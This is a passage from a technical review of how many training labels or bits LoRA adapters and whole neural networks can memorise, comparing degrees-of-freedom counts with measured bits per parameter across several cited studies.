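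A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Steele's method for finding mislabelled samples trains a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on the same data and flags the samples that the larger one fits much better. On AG News with 30% noise, it flagged about 91% of the wrong labels, and about 91% of its flags were correct. The justification assumes that there are far more wrong labels than degrees of freedom in the small adapter, and far fewer than in the large one. The full training set would have about 36,000 wrong labels. The two adapters have 6,128 and 24,320 degrees of freedom per matrix, or 73,536 and 291,840 in total. The assumption fails under either count, because both adapters are too small by the per-matrix count and both are large enough by the total. The method works anyway, probably because the larger adapter starts to memorise wrong labels earlier in training, as another of Steele's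 theorems implies for a linearised model.

Steele also derives that the best rank for test error grows as a power of n/d, and finds that rank 8 does best on AG News. The AG News experiment uses only one dataset size, so it can't show how the best rank changes with n.

### Rank against dataset size

Thinking Machines Lab compared ranks over a growing amount of data. It trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 and fully fine-tuned models on one dataset of instructions and one of reasoning problems, tuning the learning rate for each setting. At first, the high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed the same learning curve. Low-rank adapters left this curve after a number of steps that increased with rank. Their loss then fell more slowly, but did not level off at a distinct floor.

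The missing floor is consistent with the count because these runs lasted only one epoch. Each step used new examples, so the loss measured how well the adapter had learned the general pattern. An interpolation threshold concerns repeated training on a fixed set.

Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, trained adapters on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while the other ranks matched it at every size. This comparison also measures the quality of the finished model, not its fit to the training labels.

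*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) measures memorisation with a membership-inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The attack became more successful as the rank grew, but only up to a rank of about 50. The paper considers whether the improvement stopped because the adapter had more parameters than there were data, but rejects this explanation because the adapter had 52 million parameters and the dataset 558 million numbers. Those 558 million numbers are the entries of the input vectors, not the labels the model has to fit. The 2,898 training sequences contain only about 110,000 tokens to predict, so at rank 50 the adapter had nearly 500 parameters per token. The number of tokens to predict is the count that matters for fitting, which makes the rejected explanation the more plausible one.

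### Filling an adapter with random tokens

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, came closest to the random-label test for a fixed adapter. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704. If the trained model gives a sequence probability p, a compression program can use the model to store it in −log₂ p bits. Tan and colleagues count the bits saved, 704 minus that number, as memorised, or zero if the difference is negative, and sum over the dataset. The tokens contain no pattern, so the model can save bits only by storing the sequences.

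The table shows the results for different numbers of sequences after 16,000 training steps. The adapter has rank 1 and 550,000 parameters, and the base model is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights.

| Sequences | Random tokens | Share of the bits stored | Bits stored per adapter parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 51,200 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 1,600 | 102,400 | 93% | 1.9 |
| 3,200 | 204,800 | 54% | 2.2 |
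| 6,400 | 409,600 | 0% | 0 |

The adapter fits nearly all of the data only up to a size somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Counting one token per degree of freedom would predict no difficulty in any row, because the adapter has more parameters than even the largest dataset has tokens. The zero in the last row comes partly from the measure. The pretrained model starts with confident wrong predictions about random tokens, so it needs about 1,068 bits per sequence instead of 704, and the measure stays at zero until the adapter removes that excess.

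Measured capacity also depends on training time. When Tan and colleagues continued the run on 3,200 sequences to 64,000 steps, the adapter stored 2.5 bits per parameter. A model with only 2.2 million weights was small enough to train for 256,000 steps. Its capacities measured at 16,000 steps were 14–34% below the final ones, and they still rose by 2–7% in the last doubling of steps. All these capacities are therefore lower bounds.

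On that small model the capacity also depended on features that the degrees of freedom leave out:

- **Rank.** Adapters on all layers stored 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.40 at rank 16. The count predicts a slight change the other way, since the r² correction leaves rank 16 with 2% fewer degrees of freedom per parameter.
- **Position.** With about 37,000 parameters each, an adapter on the attention matrices stored 2.03 bits per parameter and one on the MLP matrices, which process each token position separately, stored 3.06.
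- **Output scale.** On a frozen network with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. One more trainable number, which multiplied all the output scores, raised this to 3.23. The random network's scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did.

An adapter may also fail to fit its training data because of how the loss weights tokens. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to recite a long text with parts replaced by random tokens. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning reproduced 40% of the tokens at rank 128 and 48% at rank 256. A modified loss that focuses on tokens predicted with probability below one half reached 100% at both ranks. The adapters therefore had enough capacity, but ordinary training did not find the solution.

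Xu and colleagues also fitted a power law for how much the loss falls as rank rises and text length shrinks. They left out runs that ended with an average loss below 0.69, so the law describes only adapters far from a complete fit and cannot be used to locate a threshold.

In ordinary fine-tuning, most of the capacity seems to go unused. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. It answered about 95% of new additions correctly and stored only about 193 bits specific to the training examples. At two bits per parameter, it could have stored over four million. Like the labels in the section on low-rank rules, the sums follow a rule that the network can represent. Adapters also store facts that follow no rule. When eight-digit numbers, which contain about 26 bits each, were planted in another dataset, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of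 a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

### How many samples a whole network fits

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured the threshold directly for networks trained from scratch. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it classified every training example correctly, they reinitialised it with new random weights and used a larger sample. The largest sample that the network fitted perfectly is its effective model complexity. After a failure, they repeated the run with three other random seeds. They also checked that the gradient was small, that the loss had stabilised and that the loss did not curve downwards in any direction. These checks rule out runs that stopped early or got stuck at a saddle point, but they can't show whether a run failed because it reached a spurious local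 minimum or because no weights fit the data.

With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, although the number of images they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With the true labels, they fitted more images, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, could fit more images than they had parameters.

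Convolutional networks fitted more training examples than fully connected networks or vision transformers of the same size, even when the labels were random. Adding layers raised this capacity more than widening them did, and weight decay lowered it.

With true labels, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of samples, fitted more images than gradient descent on the full dataset. This advantage disappeared with random labels, so it seems to come from finding the pattern rather than from a greater ability to memorise. Networks with a larger difference between the number of images they could fit with true labels and with random labels also generalised better. For convolutional networks, this difference had a correlation of −0.93 with the generalisation gap (how much worse a network does on new data than on training data).

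Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues concluded that neural networks waste parameters. A convolutional network fitted more samples per trainable parameter, with both kinds of labels, when they trained it only within a random low-dimensional subspace of its weights than when they trained all the weights. LoRA also restricts training to a small set of directions, but Tan and colleagues found that it stores slightly less information per parameter than full fine-tuning, which reached 3.95 bits per parameter on the same small model.

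### Bits per parameter

Tan and colleagues used a method from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens for a million steps each. As the dataset grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision holds no training data.

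Morris and colleagues found that test loss on real text rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell once it exceeded that capacity. This is double descent in sample size, with the threshold measured in bits. They suggest that a model that has no capacity left to store individual texts has to store what the texts have in common.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applied the method to much smaller transformers, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and found a slope of only 0.785 bits per parameter (95% interval 0.766 to 0.825). A straight line fits the points very well, but each point averages only two random seeds.

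| Model and training | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|
| GPT-style transformers from scratch, 16-bit weights (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 |
| Full fine-tuning of a 2.2-million-weight model (Tan and colleagues) | 3.95 |
| LoRA of rank 16 on all layers of the same model | 3.4 |
| LoRA of rank 1 on all layers of the same model | 2.4 |
| Small transformers in the grokking study | 0.8 |

Training settings probably explain much of the difference between the grokking study and the others. The grokking study used strong weight decay and dropout, which switched off a random 20% of certain units at each step. Both work against memorisation, and Tan and colleagues used neither. Runs could also stop when the loss had not improved for 100 epochs. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time to see which matters most.

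The same study shows how a time limit lowers a measured threshold. The transformers needed roughly 12·e^(11f) epochs to reach 99% accuracy on random labels, where f is the information in the labels divided by the model's estimated capacity. A model needs about 36 epochs to fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,000 to fill half. The study limited training to 5,000 epochs, so a model could not finish fitting labels that filled much more than half its capacity.

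### Bits and exact labels measure different things

An exact fit to real-valued labels has no finite capacity in bits, because a real number has infinitely many digits. A linear model with p weights can exactly fit slightly fewer than p random labels. If we require an accuracy of 1% of the labels' spread, each label contains about log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so the model stores about 6.6 bits per weight. If we require one part in a million, the model stores about 20 bits per weight for the same number of labels, and the weights need correspondingly more digits.

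For classes, the precision of the weights sets a limit. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. One setting chosen in advance gets n random labels from V classes right with probability V⁻ⁿ. For some setting to have a realistic chance of fitting them all, we need

n·log₂V ≤ bP.

A 32-bit weight can store at most 32 bits, about eight times what Morris and colleagues and Tan and colleagues measured per parameter. Some models have lower limits because of their structure. Cover's linear classifier can fit two binary labels per weight, so it stores 2 bits per weight, and the linear associative memory of Giorlandino and colleagues stores about 0.72.

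An interpolation threshold is the sample size at which a model first fails to fit a label, while a capacity in bits includes sequences that the model has stored only partly. In the experiment, the rank-1 adapter stored the most bits at 3,200 sequences, when it fitted only about half of the data. It came close to a complete fit only with 800 sequences or fewer.

The two measures give nearly the same rank for Steele's AG News data. If 40% of the labels move to a random other class, even a model that knows the correct topics needs about 1.6 bits per item to reproduce the noisy labels, or 193,000 bits for the full training set. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for attention matrices, the adapter needs rank 6, compared with rank 7 from the degrees of freedom. Both estimates are consistent with ranks 2 and 4 failing and ranks 32 and 64 nearly succeeding.

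Changing the number of classes would help show whether degrees of freedom or bits set the limit. The number of degrees of freedom doesn't depend on the number of classes, but a random label carries 1 bit with two classes and 6.6 bits with 100, so a fixed budget of bits should run out after fewer samples when there are more classes. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by merging classes at random. Their convolutional networks instead fitted more randomly labelled images when there were more classes. They attribute this to the networks' preference for correct labels over random ones. With few classes, random labels force the network to put more images of different things into the same class.
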